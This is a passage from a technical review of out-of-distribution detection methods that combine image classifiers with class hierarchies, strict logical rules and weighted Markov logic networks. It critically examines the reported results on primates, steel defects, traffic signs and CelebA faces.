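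An unknown ape is most likely to get the label of a similar known ape. An orangutan labelled "gorilla" and "ape" gives a valid state, even though the ape network's label was correct and would have helped to identify the orangutan as an incongruent event. The rules can detect the orangutan only if the species network labels it a macaque or one of the broader networks mislabels it.

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) also uses subclass conflicts, but to defend against adversarial inputs. An attacker who makes one network classify an image as a cat must also make another network classify it as an animal, or the conflict lowers the final probability of "cat". The system uses the rule to correct its answer, so it does not have to decide whether the image is OOD.

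### The PrimateNet experiment

Kirchheim and colleagues took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English that records which concepts are kinds of others. ImageNet's classes correspond to WordNet concepts, so a program could convert these relations into subclass rules and add exclusion rules for categories at the same level. The resulting dataset, PrimateNet, has 16 classes, each with 1,300 training images and 50 test images.

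With one network for the 16 classes and seven yes/no networks for the broader categories, the state space has $16 \times 2^7 = 2{,}048$ states. If the class is "gibbon", the subclass rules require "yes" for "lesser ape" and "ape". The exclusion rules then require "no" for the other five categories, so only one of the 128 combinations of yes/no outputs is valid. The same holds for every class, so 16 states are valid and 2,032 are not. Adding exhaustiveness rules would not change these counts, because in each valid state the class is already a known member of every category marked "yes".

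For the outliers, Kirchheim and colleagues used seven collections, among them textures, images made to fool classifiers, and iNaturalist photographs of living things. These are the results in percent, where the versions marked with a plus have an extra "primate" detector trained on ten unrelated ImageNet classes:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.95 | 22.13 |
| Ensemble | 95.89 | 14.12 |
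| Strict check | 73.90 | 100.00 |
| LogicOOD | 92.19 | 15.46 |
| Logic+ | 89.45 | 55.94 |
| LogicOOD+ | 94.35 | 10.89 |
| ViM | 99.59 | 1.74 |

The seven extra networks helped without the rules, since the ensemble beat MSP on both measures. Adding the rules made the results worse, lowering AUROC by 3.7 points. ViM beat all of these methods without using the hierarchy.

The AUROC values allow a rough estimate of how many ordinary images the rules rejected. Let $f$ be the share of ordinary images with an invalid state, and $t$ the share of outliers. The strict check's AUROC of 73.90% means that $t - f$ is 47.8 percentage points. By the same reasoning as for traffic signs, the rejected primates lower LogicOOD's AUROC, compared with a perfect ranking, by

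$$f\left(1 - \frac{t}{2}\right)$$

This loss cannot exceed LogicOOD's 7.8-point shortfall from 100%, so $f$ is at most about 11%. It must also be large enough to explain the 3.7-point drop from the ensemble, so $f$ is at least about 5%. The rules therefore rejected roughly 40 to 88 of the 800 test images, while catching 53% to 59% of the outliers. For traffic signs, the rules rejected at most 0.23% of ordinary images.

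The primate system has eight detectors instead of three, and its classes are more alike than many traffic signs are. The rules caught far fewer outliers than the 99% expected if outliers produced all 2,048 states equally often.

The auxiliary outliers reduced the number of missed outliers but not the number of rejected primates. LogicOOD+ therefore has a better (lower) FPR95 than the ensemble but a worse (lower) AUROC. A rejected primate stays at the top of the ranking whatever else improves, so it lowers AUROC through its comparison with every outlier ranked below it, but it adds only one false alarm to FPR95. Temperature scaling, which made no difference for traffic signs, raised LogicOOD's FPR95 on primates to 19.21%.

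### Rejecting an image that the classifier got wrong

The class network mislabelled 18.6% of all ordinary primate images and 46.8% of the rejected ones, which implies that the rules were almost four times as likely to reject a mislabelled primate as a correctly labelled one. But if the rules rejected between 5% and 11% of ordinary images, they caught only between 13% and 28% of the mislabelled ones. Most of the remaining errors were probably confusions between close relatives. If the class network mistakes one lesser ape for another, all the broader labels still fit.

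Every rejected primate is a false alarm under the task's definition. Kirchheim and colleagues accept this but also say that the consistency check can detect misclassified images. Weinshall and colleagues similarly found that comparing their two speech systems revealed recognition errors as well as unknown words.

A user who will act on the label may prefer no answer to a wrong one, but 53.2% of the rejected primates had the right label. Rejecting this group is worthwhile if acting on a wrong label is more than $0.532/0.468 \approx 1.14$ times as bad as discarding a right one. That condition seems easy to meet in a hospital or a car, provided that a person or a cautious fallback takes over. The case for rejection is weaker for someone sorting thousands of wildlife photographs, and a zoologist looking for new species gains nothing from badly lit photographs of gibbons.

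Rejecting images can therefore be useful, but that doesn't make the rules a good way to choose them. A simpler system could reject the same number of images by choosing those on which the class network is least confident. If more than 46.8% of those were mislabelled, it would catch more errors than the rules do, with one network instead of eight. Kirchheim and colleagues do not report this comparison, and their AUROC figures cannot replace it because they count correctly and incorrectly labelled primates alike.

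LogicOOD gives every invalid state the same outlier score, although the program could also report which rule the state broke. This would help the user identify the kind of problem, since "gibbon but not ape" suggests a faulty prediction and "ape but no known ape" suggests a new species.

### Consistency as a matter of degree

A hierarchy can also influence an outlier score without dividing states into valid and invalid ones. Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, used this approach to find new types of defect in hot-rolled steel. Their 3,732 images show 13 types of defect in eight broader categories. They trained a single classifier on soft labels, which give most of the probability to the correct type and a little to the others, with more for types in the same category:

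$$l_k(i) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, d(k,i))}{\sum_j \exp(-\beta\, d(j,i))}$$

Here $i$ is the correct type and $d(k,i)$ is its distance from type $k$ in the hierarchy. In this two-level hierarchy, the distance is 0.5 within a category and 1 across categories. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The outlier score then compares the classifier's probabilities $f_k(x)$ with the soft label of its preferred type $\hat{y}$:

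$$D(x) = -\sum_k l_k(\hat{y}) \log f_k(x)$$

Suppose that types A and B belong to one category and C to another. With $\beta = 2$, the soft label for A assigns 0.665 to A, 0.245 to B and 0.090 to C. A classifier that returns exactly these probabilities gets a score of 0.83, the lowest possible for a prediction of A. If it instead returns 0.090 for B and 0.245 for C, the score rises to 0.99. The image is then more suspicious because C is a less plausible second choice than B, even though no rule forbids it. MSP cannot distinguish the two predictions, since the highest probability is 0.665 in both.

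Sergin and colleagues tested the method on four types of defect, each time removing one type from the training images and treating it as the outlier. With ordinary training and MSP, the AUROC was above 0.9 for one type, around 0.8 for two others and about 0.7 for the last, which had only 18 images. Hierarchical training and scoring raised the median AUROC for all four types. They also found that an ordinary classifier's second and third choices did not follow the hierarchy, even for known defects. After hierarchical training, the choices followed it for known defects but departed from it at some ranks for new ones.

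The size of $\beta$ raises doubt about how much of the improvement comes from the hierarchy. Runs with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 100$ both worked fairly well in most cases. At $\beta = 100$, another type in the same category receives a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which makes the label effectively an ordinary one, and Sergin and colleagues prove that the score becomes equivalent to MSP as $\beta$ grows. The hierarchy therefore cannot explain the good results at this setting. At $\beta = 10$, which they recommend, the other type receives about 0.7%, so the hierarchy could have a small effect.

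*Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) encodes the class hierarchy in the network's features instead of in the labels. Its method places the classes in a curved space so that the distances between them match those in the hierarchy, and trains the network to map each image close to its class.

### Giving a broader label instead of rejecting

Hierarchies also let a system give a more general label instead of just accepting or rejecting a specific one. If its confidence is low for "gibbon" but high for "ape", it can answer "ape". This is less informative than the right specific label but better than a wrong one, and it suits both an unclear photograph of a gibbon and a clear photograph of an unknown ape.

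In *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022) built such a system with one image network and a separate softmax for every broader category. Each softmax divides probability among only the categories directly below its own. The probability of a species is the product of the probabilities along its path, so if "ape" has a probability of 0.9 and "gibbon" has 0.5 among the apes, "gibbon" has an overall probability of 0.45. To make a prediction, the program finds the most probable species, follows its path down from the top, and stops before the path probability drops below a threshold.

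Training can include a second objective that teaches each softmax to spread its probability evenly when an image is outside its category, such as when the softmax for dog breeds receives an image of a bird. ID images of one category serve as outliers for another, so this doesn't require collecting auxiliary outliers.

As an ordinary OOD detector, the system outperformed MSP on 100 ImageNet classes but not on the full ImageNet hierarchy. With 100 classes, its best score was the lowest entropy along the path, where entropy measures how evenly a softmax spreads its probability. This score reached an AUROC of 94.38%, compared with 90.25% for MSP. On the full hierarchy, its AUROC fell to 62.04%. The path probability did better, at 77.73%, but MSP reached 77.96% without a hierarchy. Chen and colleagues suspect that their training gave too little weight to some branches of the deep, unbalanced hierarchy.

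They also measured how often the system chose the right level of the hierarchy. For an unknown species of bird, the correct answer is "bird". On the 100-class problem, the system was right for 73% of OOD images and 74% of ID images. With a separate threshold for each category, accuracy on ID images fell from 82.75% to 74.46%, but the average distance between the predicted and the correct category hardly changed, from 0.4045 to 0.4005 steps in the hierarchy. The system lost some correct species labels, but it also replaced some wrong ones with broader labels that were closer to the truth.

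### ProHOC: a network for every level

*ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) trains a separate network for each level of the hierarchy. The network for broad categories can learn features that all cats share, such as ear shape, while the network for breeds must rely on details such as fur patterns. An unfamiliar breed should therefore get a confident prediction from the broad network and an uncertain one from the breed network. ProHOC turns this disagreement into a probability by adding the answer "something else in this category" to every broader category.

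No training images exist for the added answer, so ProHOC estimates its probability from the more specific network. For a category $c$, it computes

$$s(c) = H(c) + 1 - \sum_{y} p(y)$$

The sum runs over the known members $y$ of the category, so $1 - \sum p(y)$ is the probability that the specific network assigns to labels outside the category. $H(c)$ is the entropy among the known members, which is high when the network spreads probability evenly across them. Dividing $s(c)$ and the members' probabilities by their total makes them add up to 1.

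Suppose the broad network gives "ape" a probability of 0.9. The specific network gives 0.4 to "gibbon", 0.3 to "gorilla" and the remaining 0.3 to various monkeys. The entropy between gibbon and gorilla is 0.68, so $s(ape) = 0.68 + 0.30 = 0.98$. After division by the total of 1.68, "some other ape" has a probability of 0.58 and "gibbon" has 0.24. Multiplying the probability of "some other ape" by 0.9 gives 0.53 for an unknown ape. Without the entropy term, "some other ape" would have had 0.3, less than the 0.4 for "gibbon".

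A classifier that must choose a species cannot answer "ape, species unknown". ProHOC allows this answer because it does not assume that the known subclasses are exhaustive. An exhaustiveness rule would make the same state invalid, but both approaches use it to identify an outlier. ProHOC has the advantage that its answer includes the broader category.

Wallin and colleagues compared the method with a network that always names a species or other specific class, and with Chen and colleagues' system. The table gives accuracy in percent for ID images, followed by accuracy for OOD images, where the right answer is the closest known broader category:

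| Dataset | Specific classes only | Chen and colleagues | ProHOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 79.7 / 0.0 | 76.8 / 7.8 | 62.5 / 30.3 |
| Animals and plants (iNaturalist19) | 72.4 / 0.0 | 68.1 / 8.4 | 57.7 / 35.6 |
| Aircraft | 84.7 / 0.0 | 77.9 / 14.4 | 78.0 / 22.7 |

The zeros occur because that network has no broader labels to output. The low OOD figures for Chen and colleagues' system are more surprising after the 73% in their own experiment, particularly because Wallin and colleagues tuned its thresholds on the test data, which should have helped it. The choice of outliers explains at least part of the difference. In the 100-class experiment, 15 of the 17 held-out classes came from high in the hierarchy and were easy to distinguish from the known classes. Wallin and colleagues took outliers from various depths and gave each category equal weight.

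ProHOC recognises many more outliers than the other two methods but labels fewer ID images correctly. On iNaturalist19, its accuracy is 14.7 points lower than the specific network's on ID images and 35.6 points higher on outliers. Its overall exact-match accuracy is therefore higher only if more than about 29% of inputs are outliers, which would be unusual in most applications. ProHOC compares better when errors are measured by distance in the hierarchy. Its answers on ID images were 0.78 steps from the truth on average, compared with 0.85 for the specific network, because a broader label is often closer than a wrong species. ProHOC's answers were also closer on average for aircraft, but not for the ImageNet subset.

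Using separate networks is worthwhile in some domains. Wallin and colleagues tested whether a broad network recognises the category of an unknown object better than a specific network whose probabilities they summed within each category. On aircraft, the broad network was right 67.3% of the time and the specific one 50.3%. On the other two datasets, the difference was less than three percentage points.

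One analysis counted misclassified ID images as outliers, so a detector gained credit for not choosing the wrong subclass. The F1 score, which combines the share of outliers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.56 to 0.59 for ProHOC's full formula and from 0.51 to 0.55 for entropy alone. Reporting results both ways would have been useful for PrimateNet, where misclassified ID images make up nearly half of the false alarms.

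The correct answer for an image from outside the whole hierarchy is "something else" at the top level. With this option, ProHOC correctly placed between 78% and 94% of the images from three unrelated collections in the aircraft experiment, but its average accuracy on known and unknown aircraft fell from 50.3% to 47.1%.

Unknown subclasses remain difficult because they resemble known ones. In *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), a hierarchical classifier for human activities mistook running, which was not in its training data, for a very similar known activity. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) found that when a fully trained ProHOC model predicted a broader label, its confidence was a poor guide to whether that label was exactly right. However, 59.2% of these predictions were either the correct category or a broader one containing it. Summing the probabilities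 of a category and all its subcategories gave a confidence that did track accuracy. In the example above, this sum is 0.9 for "ape", whether the animal is a gibbon, a gorilla or neither.

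## Weighted rules with Markov logic networks

Every gibbon is an ape, so the primate rules are true of every correctly described primate. Few facts about people's faces are as dependable. People with grey hair are usually not young, but some go grey at 25. If the knowledge base contains the rule

$$grey\ hair(x) \rightarrow \neg young(x)$$

the strict check rejects these people even when every network describes them correctly. Without the rule, the check ignores a real regularity. Young faces with grey hair are rare among ordinary photographs, so a report of one is some evidence that the image is something else.

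Ambiguous labels add to the problem. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports that two people who independently labelled 1,000 of the celebrity photographs disagreed about "young" on 169 and about grey hair on 37. Networks trained on such labels learn the ambiguity, so ordinary faces near the borderline can break the rule too.

Richardson and Domingos (2006) note in *Markov logic networks* that in most domains it is very hard to find rules that are both informative and always true. They give each rule a weight, so a state that breaks a rule becomes less probable rather than impossible. A higher weight means a larger drop in probability. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* adds a Markov logic network to statistical models to strengthen guarantees of robustness to small changes in the input. Kirchheim and Ortmeier use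 a Markov logic network to detect OOD images.

### The probability of a state

A Markov logic network (MLN) assigns a probability to every state $z$:

$$W(z) = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(z), \qquad P(z) = \frac{e^{W(z)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}} e^{W(z')}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, and $\varphi_i(z)$ is 1 if the state $z$ satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, so $W(z)$ is the total weight of the satisfied rules. In the general definition, $\varphi_i$ counts how many objects or groups of objects satisfy the rule, but here the only object is the image. The normalising sum $Z$ makes the probabilities of all states add up to 1.

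With only the grey-hair rule and its two yes/no attributes, there are four states, and only "young with grey hair" breaks the rule. If the weight is 2, the rule-breaking state gets a value of $e^0 = 1$ and each of the other three gets $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Dividing each value by their sum, 23.2, gives a probability of 4.3% for the rule-breaking state and 31.9% for each of the others. With a weight of 0, all four states have a probability of 25%. With a weight of 5, the probability of the rule-breaking state falls to 0.2%.

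If some states satisfy every rule, the probability becomes divided equally among these valid states as all the weights grow without limit. The MLN then separates valid from invalid states as the strict check does. Finite weights also make contradictory rules usable. If one rule requires everyone to be young and another requires nobody to be, the strict check rejects every image, whereas an MLN assigns a higher probability to the state that satisfies the rule with the higher weight.

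### Fitting the weights

The weights come from ID data. Kirchheim and Ortmeier first train the concept detectors and then choose the weights that make the states of ordinary images as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(z)$. For $n$ images with states $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, the slope of the average log-probability with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(z_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \varphi_i(z_j) - \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} P(z)\,\varphi_i(z)$$

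The first term is the share of ordinary images that satisfy the rule, and the second is the share that the MLN predicts. If the data satisfy a rule more often than the MLN predicts, fitting raises the rule's weight. The fit is complete when the two shares match for every rule. Richardson and Domingos note that the average log-probability is a concave function of the weights, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

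For the grey-hair rule alone, the solution has a simple form. If a share $s$ of ordinary faces satisfies the rule, then

$$w = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \ln 3$$

The $\ln 3$ comes from the fact that three of the four states satisfy the rule, so a state drawn at random would satisfy it 75% of the time. If 1% of faces are young with grey hair, the weight is 3.5. If the data satisfy the rule 75% of the time, the weight is 0. If they satisfy it only 60% of the time, the weight is −0.7, and breaking the rule makes a state more probable.

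If no ordinary image breaks a rule, that rule has no best weight, because raising the weight always improves the fit slightly. The final weight therefore depends on when training stops. Kirchheim and Ortmeier start every weight at −1 and run the L-BFGS optimiser for ten passes with a learning rate of 0.01.

The stop-sign rule has a learned weight of about 4.89, so each of the 39 states that break it is $e^{4.89} \approx 133$ times less probable than a valid state. If the 43 valid states have nearly all the probability, the 39 states together have about $39/(43 \times 133) \approx 0.7\%$. If training had fully converged, about 0.7% of the training images would have to break this rule. In the 2024 experiment, at most 0.23% of ordinary signs broke any of the 43 rules. The optimiser probably stopped well before the best value, so the weight reflects the length of training as much as the reliability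 of the rule.

### A score without the normalising sum

An outlier score only has to put images in the right order. The normalising sum is the same for every image and the exponential function preserves order, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier drop both. Their rule score is minus the total weight of the rules that the state satisfies:

$$D_{\mathcal{M}}(x) = -\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

Suppose that a knowledge base for faces has three rules:

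- The beard rule, with a weight of 4.9, says that a person who is not male has no beard.
- The grey-hair rule, with a weight of 2.0, says that a person with grey hair is not young.
- The lipstick rule, with a weight of 0.5, says that a person wearing lipstick also wears heavy make-up.

A face that satisfies all three has a score of −7.4. Breaking a rule raises the score by that rule's weight:

| Rules broken | Score |
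|---|---|
| none | −7.4 |
| lipstick | −6.9 |
| grey hair | −5.4 |
| grey hair and lipstick | −4.9 |
| beard | −2.5 |
| beard and grey hair | −0.5 |
| all three | 0 |

Breaking the beard rule counts for more than breaking both of the other rules. The strict check would reject every face in the table except the first, including that of someone who wears lipstick but little other make-up.

To turn these scores back into probabilities, we need the normalising sum. The three rules involve six yes/no attributes, which form 64 states, and the sum over them is about 55,600. Of these states, 27 satisfy every rule, and each has a probability of $e^{7.4}/55{,}600 \approx 2.9\%$. A state that breaks only the beard rule has a probability of 0.022%, 134 times lower.

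A program can also explain the score by listing the broken rules and how much each one added. For a supposed stop sign that isn't an octagon, the list would show 4.89 for the stop-sign rule.

### Multiplying by another detector's score

Rules ignore everything about an image except its predicted state, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier combine them with an ordinary detector $D$, such as the ensemble or the Mahalanobis method. These detectors use different scales. To put them on a common one, the combination uses the survival probability, the chance that a random ID image scores at least as high as the image in question:

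$$p_D(x) = P\big(D(X) \geq D(x)\big)$$

A value of 0.02 means that only 2% of ordinary images look as unusual to the detector. The combined score is the product

$$D'_{\mathcal{M}}(x) = D_{\mathcal{M}}(x) \times p_D(x)$$

Since the rule score is normally negative, a small survival probability moves the product up towards zero, which marks the image as more suspicious. The table applies this to five faces. Its last column is for a variant that keeps the exponential:

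| Face | Rules broken | Rule score | Survival probability | Product | Product with exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | −7.4 | 0.60 | −4.44 | −982 |
| B | lipstick | −6.9 | 0.60 | −4.14 | −595 |
| C | beard | −2.5 | 0.60 | −1.50 | −7.3 |
| D | none | −7.4 | 0.02 | −0.15 | −33 |
| E | beard | −2.5 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.2 |

In both columns, A is the least suspicious face and E the most. C breaks the strongest rule but looks normal to the detector, while D satisfies every rule but looks very unusual. The simple product ranks D as more suspicious than C, and the version with the exponential reverses that order.

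Kirchheim and Ortmeier write that they can leave out the normalising sum without affecting the overall ranking. This is correct, because the sum divides every product by the same number. Removing the exponential, however, preserves the ranking only when the rule score is used alone. When the score is multiplied by another factor, removing the exponential changes how much a broken rule counts. With the exponential, breaking the beard rule always has the same effect as dividing the survival probability by 134, whereas without it the effect is to multiply by $2.5/7.4 \approx 0.34$.

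The simple product has two further weaknesses. First, it ranks images as intended only while the rule score is negative. Weights can be negative, so the weights of the satisfied rules may add up to less than zero, which makes the rule score positive. If the rule score is 0.5, an image with a survival probability of 0.9 gets 0.45 and one with a survival probability of 0.01 gets 0.005, so the image that the detector finds far more unusual is ranked as safer.

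Second, each rule loses influence as the knowledge base grows. In the example, the beard rule has 66% of the total weight. Adding ten more rules of weight 4.9, all satisfied by the image, raises the total to 56.4 and cuts the beard rule's share to 9%. Breaking it then has barely more effect than a 9% decrease in the survival probability, although the rule is as reliable as before. Keeping the exponential would remove both weaknesses without requiring the normalising sum. A program could use logarithms and rank images by $D_{\mathcal{M}}(x) - \log p_D(x)$, which gives the same order.

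### Results on traffic signs

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested the method on traffic signs and on faces. Their outliers came from eight collections: two kinds of random noise, photographs of places, iNaturalist photographs, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN scenes and TinyImageNet. The table shows averages over ten training runs, in percent. The last three rows add a detector trained on auxiliary outliers:

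| Detector | Signs: AUROC | Signs: FPR95 | Faces: AUROC | Faces: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 98.96 | 3.04 | 48.68 | 85.59 |
| Ensemble | 99.80 | 0.86 | 83.43 | 43.09 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.23 | 1.85 | 95.12 | 17.77 |
| Strict check | 86.17 | 93.76 | 51.06 | 91.64 |
| LogicOOD (strict rules plus ensemble) | 99.85 | 0.48 | 54.46 | 76.55 |
| MLN | 86.16 | 93.76 | 84.13 | 41.63 |
| MLN plus ensemble | 99.89 | 0.54 | 90.42 | 24.84 |
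| MLN plus Mahalanobis | 99.71 | 1.20 | 96.01 | 14.17 |
| LogicOOD+ | 99.82 | 0.36 | 64.30 | 68.73 |
| MLN plus ensemble, with outliers | 99.95 | 0.13 | 97.42 | 8.34 |
| MLN plus Mahalanobis, with outliers | 99.93 | 0.26 | 97.86 | 7.82 |

On traffic signs, the MLN alone and the strict check give almost identical results, 86.16% and 86.17%. The form of the rules helps explain this. The class network outputs exactly one class, so a state can break only one rule. All valid states get the same score, and every invalid state scores higher as long as the weights are positive, as in the strict check.

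The weights can only change how invalid states rank against each other, depending on which rule each one breaks. This affects AUROC only when both images in a pair, the outlier and the ordinary sign, break a rule. At most about 0.23% of ordinary signs break one, so these pairs are under 0.2% of the total, and the weights could shift AUROC by less than a tenth of a point. Weighting is more useful where a state can break several rules at once or where many ordinary images break a rule.

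With the ensemble added, the MLN is slightly ahead of LogicOOD on AUROC and slightly behind on FPR95. The FPR95 values of 0.54% and 0.48% have standard errors of 0.10 and 0.08 points, so the runs give no reason to prefer either method. Kirchheim and Ortmeier report a statistically significant improvement in AUROC (p < 0.05), but that test compares the MLN combination with the ensemble alone. It supports using the rules but does not show whether weighting them is better than enforcing them.

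The MLN also raised the AUROC of all the other detectors tested on traffic signs. The gain was largest for the weakest one, simplified Hopfield energy (SHE), which compares an image's features with the average features of its predicted class. SHE's AUROC rose from 84.13% to 95.04%.

That gain is too large for the simple product if the 43 weights are roughly equal. Each rule would then have 1/43 of the total weight, and breaking one would reduce the size of the product by 2.3%. If the survival probabilities are accurate, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ordinary images, so a 2.3% change could raise AUROC by at most 2.3 points. The version with the exponential fits much better, because the 72% of outliers that break a rule would outrank nearly all ordinary signs. If SHE then ranked the other 28% as well as it ranks outliers in general, the AUROC would be about 95%. The experiments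 may have kept the exponential. Very unequal weights or closely bunched survival probabilities could also explain the result, but the paper gives only the weight for stop signs.

The MLN uses auxiliary outliers in the same way as LogicOOD+, through an extra yes/no detector and a rule about its output. On traffic signs, this cut the combination's FPR95 from 0.54% to 0.13%, compared with 0.36% for LogicOOD+. The LogicOOD+ figures are what one would expect if its rules caught practically every outlier but also rejected 0.36% of ordinary signs. Those signs would tie with the outliers at the top of the ranking, lowering the AUROC by half of 0.36 points, to 99.82%. The MLN can rank such a sign lower if the ensemble is confident about it.

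This is the clearest sign that weighting helps on traffic signs, though the benefit may not be stable. In the 2024 experiment by Kirchheim and colleagues, LogicOOD+, the strict method, had an FPR95 of 0.13%. The two papers used different outlier collections, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the FPR95 of LogicOOD+ differed as much between the papers as it did between methods within the second paper.

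### Results on faces

CelebA has no regulations that could supply rules. Kirchheim and Ortmeier used five that a search program had selected with the help of example outliers:

$$young(x)$$
$$heavy\ makeup(x) \rightarrow grey\ hair(x)$$
$$lipstick(x) \rightarrow grey\ hair(x)$$
$$lipstick(x) \rightarrow no\ beard(x)$$
$$\neg male(x) \rightarrow no\ beard(x)$$

The first rule is that everyone is young. The second is that everyone who wears heavy make-up has grey hair, and the third is that everyone who wears lipstick does. Both are false for most people who wear either. According to Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of datasets, 156,734 of the 202,598 faces are labelled "young", 95,715 "wearing lipstick" and 8,499 "gray hair". The first rule is false for 22.6% of the faces. Even if everyone with grey hair wore lipstick, the third would be false for 43% of them.

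An MLN can still use these rules because it can give them negative weights. A random state would satisfy "lipstick implies grey hair" 75% of the time, but at most 57% of the faces do, so the rule gets a weight of about −0.8 or lower when fitted by itself. A rough calculation from the label counts suggests that both grey-hair rules keep negative weights when all five rules are fitted together, while "everyone is young" gets about +1.2. Breaking "lipstick implies grey hair" then lowers the outlier score, so the rule in effect records that lipstick without grey hair is common among celebrities. Kirchheim and Ortmeier do not list the actual weights, which may differ from these estimates, partly because the optimiser may have stopped early here too.

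With weights like these, a young woman with lipstick, heavy make-up and no grey hair gets the lowest outlier score. An older man without make-up gets a higher score, although the dataset contains plenty of older men. The score measures how typical a combination of attributes is, which is quite different from detecting a contradiction, such as a stop sign classified as blue.

The MLN works moderately well. Alone, it reached an AUROC of 84.13%, about the same as the ensemble's 83.43%, given standard errors of over two points. Combining the two gave 90.42%, so their scores must make partly different mistakes. However, the rules were selected using some outliers, while the ensemble had access to none.

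The Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of 95.12% without rules. Adding the MLN raised this to 96.01% and lowered FPR95 from 17.77% to 14.17%. The standard errors for AUROC are 1.18 and 0.94 points, both larger than the 0.89-point gain, so the runs do not establish an improvement, though a run-by-run comparison might detect one.

All eight detectors scored higher with the MLN than without it, an improvement that Kirchheim and Ortmeier call consistent in their summary for lay readers. However, five of the eight combinations scored lower than the MLN alone, and only those with the ensemble, ViM and Mahalanobis scored higher. The energy score, for example, rose from 45.24% to 73.89% with the MLN, but the MLN alone reached 84.13%. On faces, the energy score separates outliers less well than chance, and multiplying by it worsens the MLN's ranking.

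The results also lack a comparison with a model that has no rules. Richardson and Domingos prove that an MLN can represent any probability distribution over a finite set of states, using one rule per state with the logarithm of that state's probability as its weight. The 14 attributes have 16,384 combinations and the training set has 150,000 faces, so a program could build a table of how often each combination occurs and flag the rare ones. If this table did as well as the MLN, the five rules would be a compact summary of attribute frequencies, with no other advantage for detection.

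Auxiliary outliers had a larger effect here than on traffic signs. They raised the MLN and ensemble combination to 97.42% and cut its FPR95 from 24.84% to 8.34%, although the 8.34% has a standard error of 5.23 points.

### The strict baseline on faces

The most striking difference in the results is on faces, where the strict check scored 51.06% and the MLN scored 84.13%. The meaning of this gap depends on which rules the strict check had to enforce. The paper does not say which rules these were, but we can make a good guess from the numbers.

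The strict check's AUROC of 51.06% means that it rejected only about 2 percentage points more of the outliers than of the ordinary faces. Adding it to the ensemble lowered the AUROC from 83.43% to 54.46%. By the calculation used for the primates, a drop of this size implies that the rules rejected between about 36% and 73% of the ordinary faces, which is more than any sensible set of strict rules for faces would reject.

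*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.252 between "young" and "wearing lipstick". Combined with the label counts, this implies that about 42% of the faces have both labels. Almost all of these break the rule "lipstick implies grey hair", and the 22.6% without the label "young" break the first rule. In total, about 64% of ordinary faces break at least one of the five learned rules. This is well inside the range, so the strict check very probably had to enforce the same five rules.

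If so, the strict check's failure was predictable. The search had kept the rules that improved a weighted detector, including some that are useful only because an MLN can reverse them with a negative weight. A strict check can't reverse a rule, so it must reject everyone who wears lipstick and doesn't have grey hair. The comparison shows that weights can make use of associations too unreliable to enforce, but not that an MLN would beat a strict check whose rules suit it.

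A fairer test would rerun the search with the strict check as the detector. The search would probably discard "everyone is young" and might keep the rules about beards, which far fewer ordinary faces break. The strict check might still do poorly, because few outliers may look like a bearded woman. But the 33-point gap in the published results combines the effect of weighting with the effect of giving the strict check rules chosen for the weighted method.

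### Different networks

The traffic-sign results so far come from one type of network, WideResNet-40. Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the experiment with three others. All of these versions used a separate network for each concept, and the rules become much less useful when the concepts share one. The table gives FPR95 in percent:

| Network | Ensemble | MLN plus ensemble | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
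| ResNet-18 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 18% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 3.9 | 2.9 | 26% |
| WideResNet-40 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 36% |
| Vision transformer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 39% |

The rules helped with every network. They removed a larger fraction of the false alarms with better networks, probably because the outputs of more accurate concept detectors break fewer rules on ordinary signs. But the absolute gain shrank from 1.8 percentage points to 0.11. Replacing ResNet-18 with the vision transformer helped far more than adding rules to ResNet-18, although the transformer also benefited from enlarged images.

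### The choice of distribution

To compute a survival probability, a program needs to know how the detector's scores are distributed over ID images. Kirchheim and Ortmeier fit a generalised extreme value distribution, a family of lopsided curves that statisticians use for phenomena such as yearly flood peaks. Its survival function is

$$p_D(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{D(x)-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right)$$

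where $\mu$ sets the position of the curve, $\sigma$ its width and $\xi$ the thickness of its tail. The choice of curve turned out to matter more than the rules did. These are AUROC values on traffic signs, in percent:

| Distribution | MLN plus ensemble | MLN plus ViM |
|---|---|---|
| Detector without MLN | 99.80 | 99.47 |
| Generalised extreme value | 99.88 | 99.80 |
| Uniform | 99.76 | 99.46 |
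| Normal | 99.07 | 98.13 |
| Generalised normal | 98.67 | 99.63 |
| Log-normal | 98.60 | 99.79 |

Adding the rules improved the ensemble by 0.08 points with the best curve but made it 0.73 points worse with a normal curve. Only the extreme value distribution improved both detectors.

A survival function never reverses the order of two scores, so a poor fit must harm detection in some other way, possibly through rounding. Most traffic signs have scores close to −1, so a normal curve fitted to them is very narrow. A somewhat blurred sign may then lie so far out in the tail that the computer rounds its survival probability to zero, the same value it gives the most extreme outliers.

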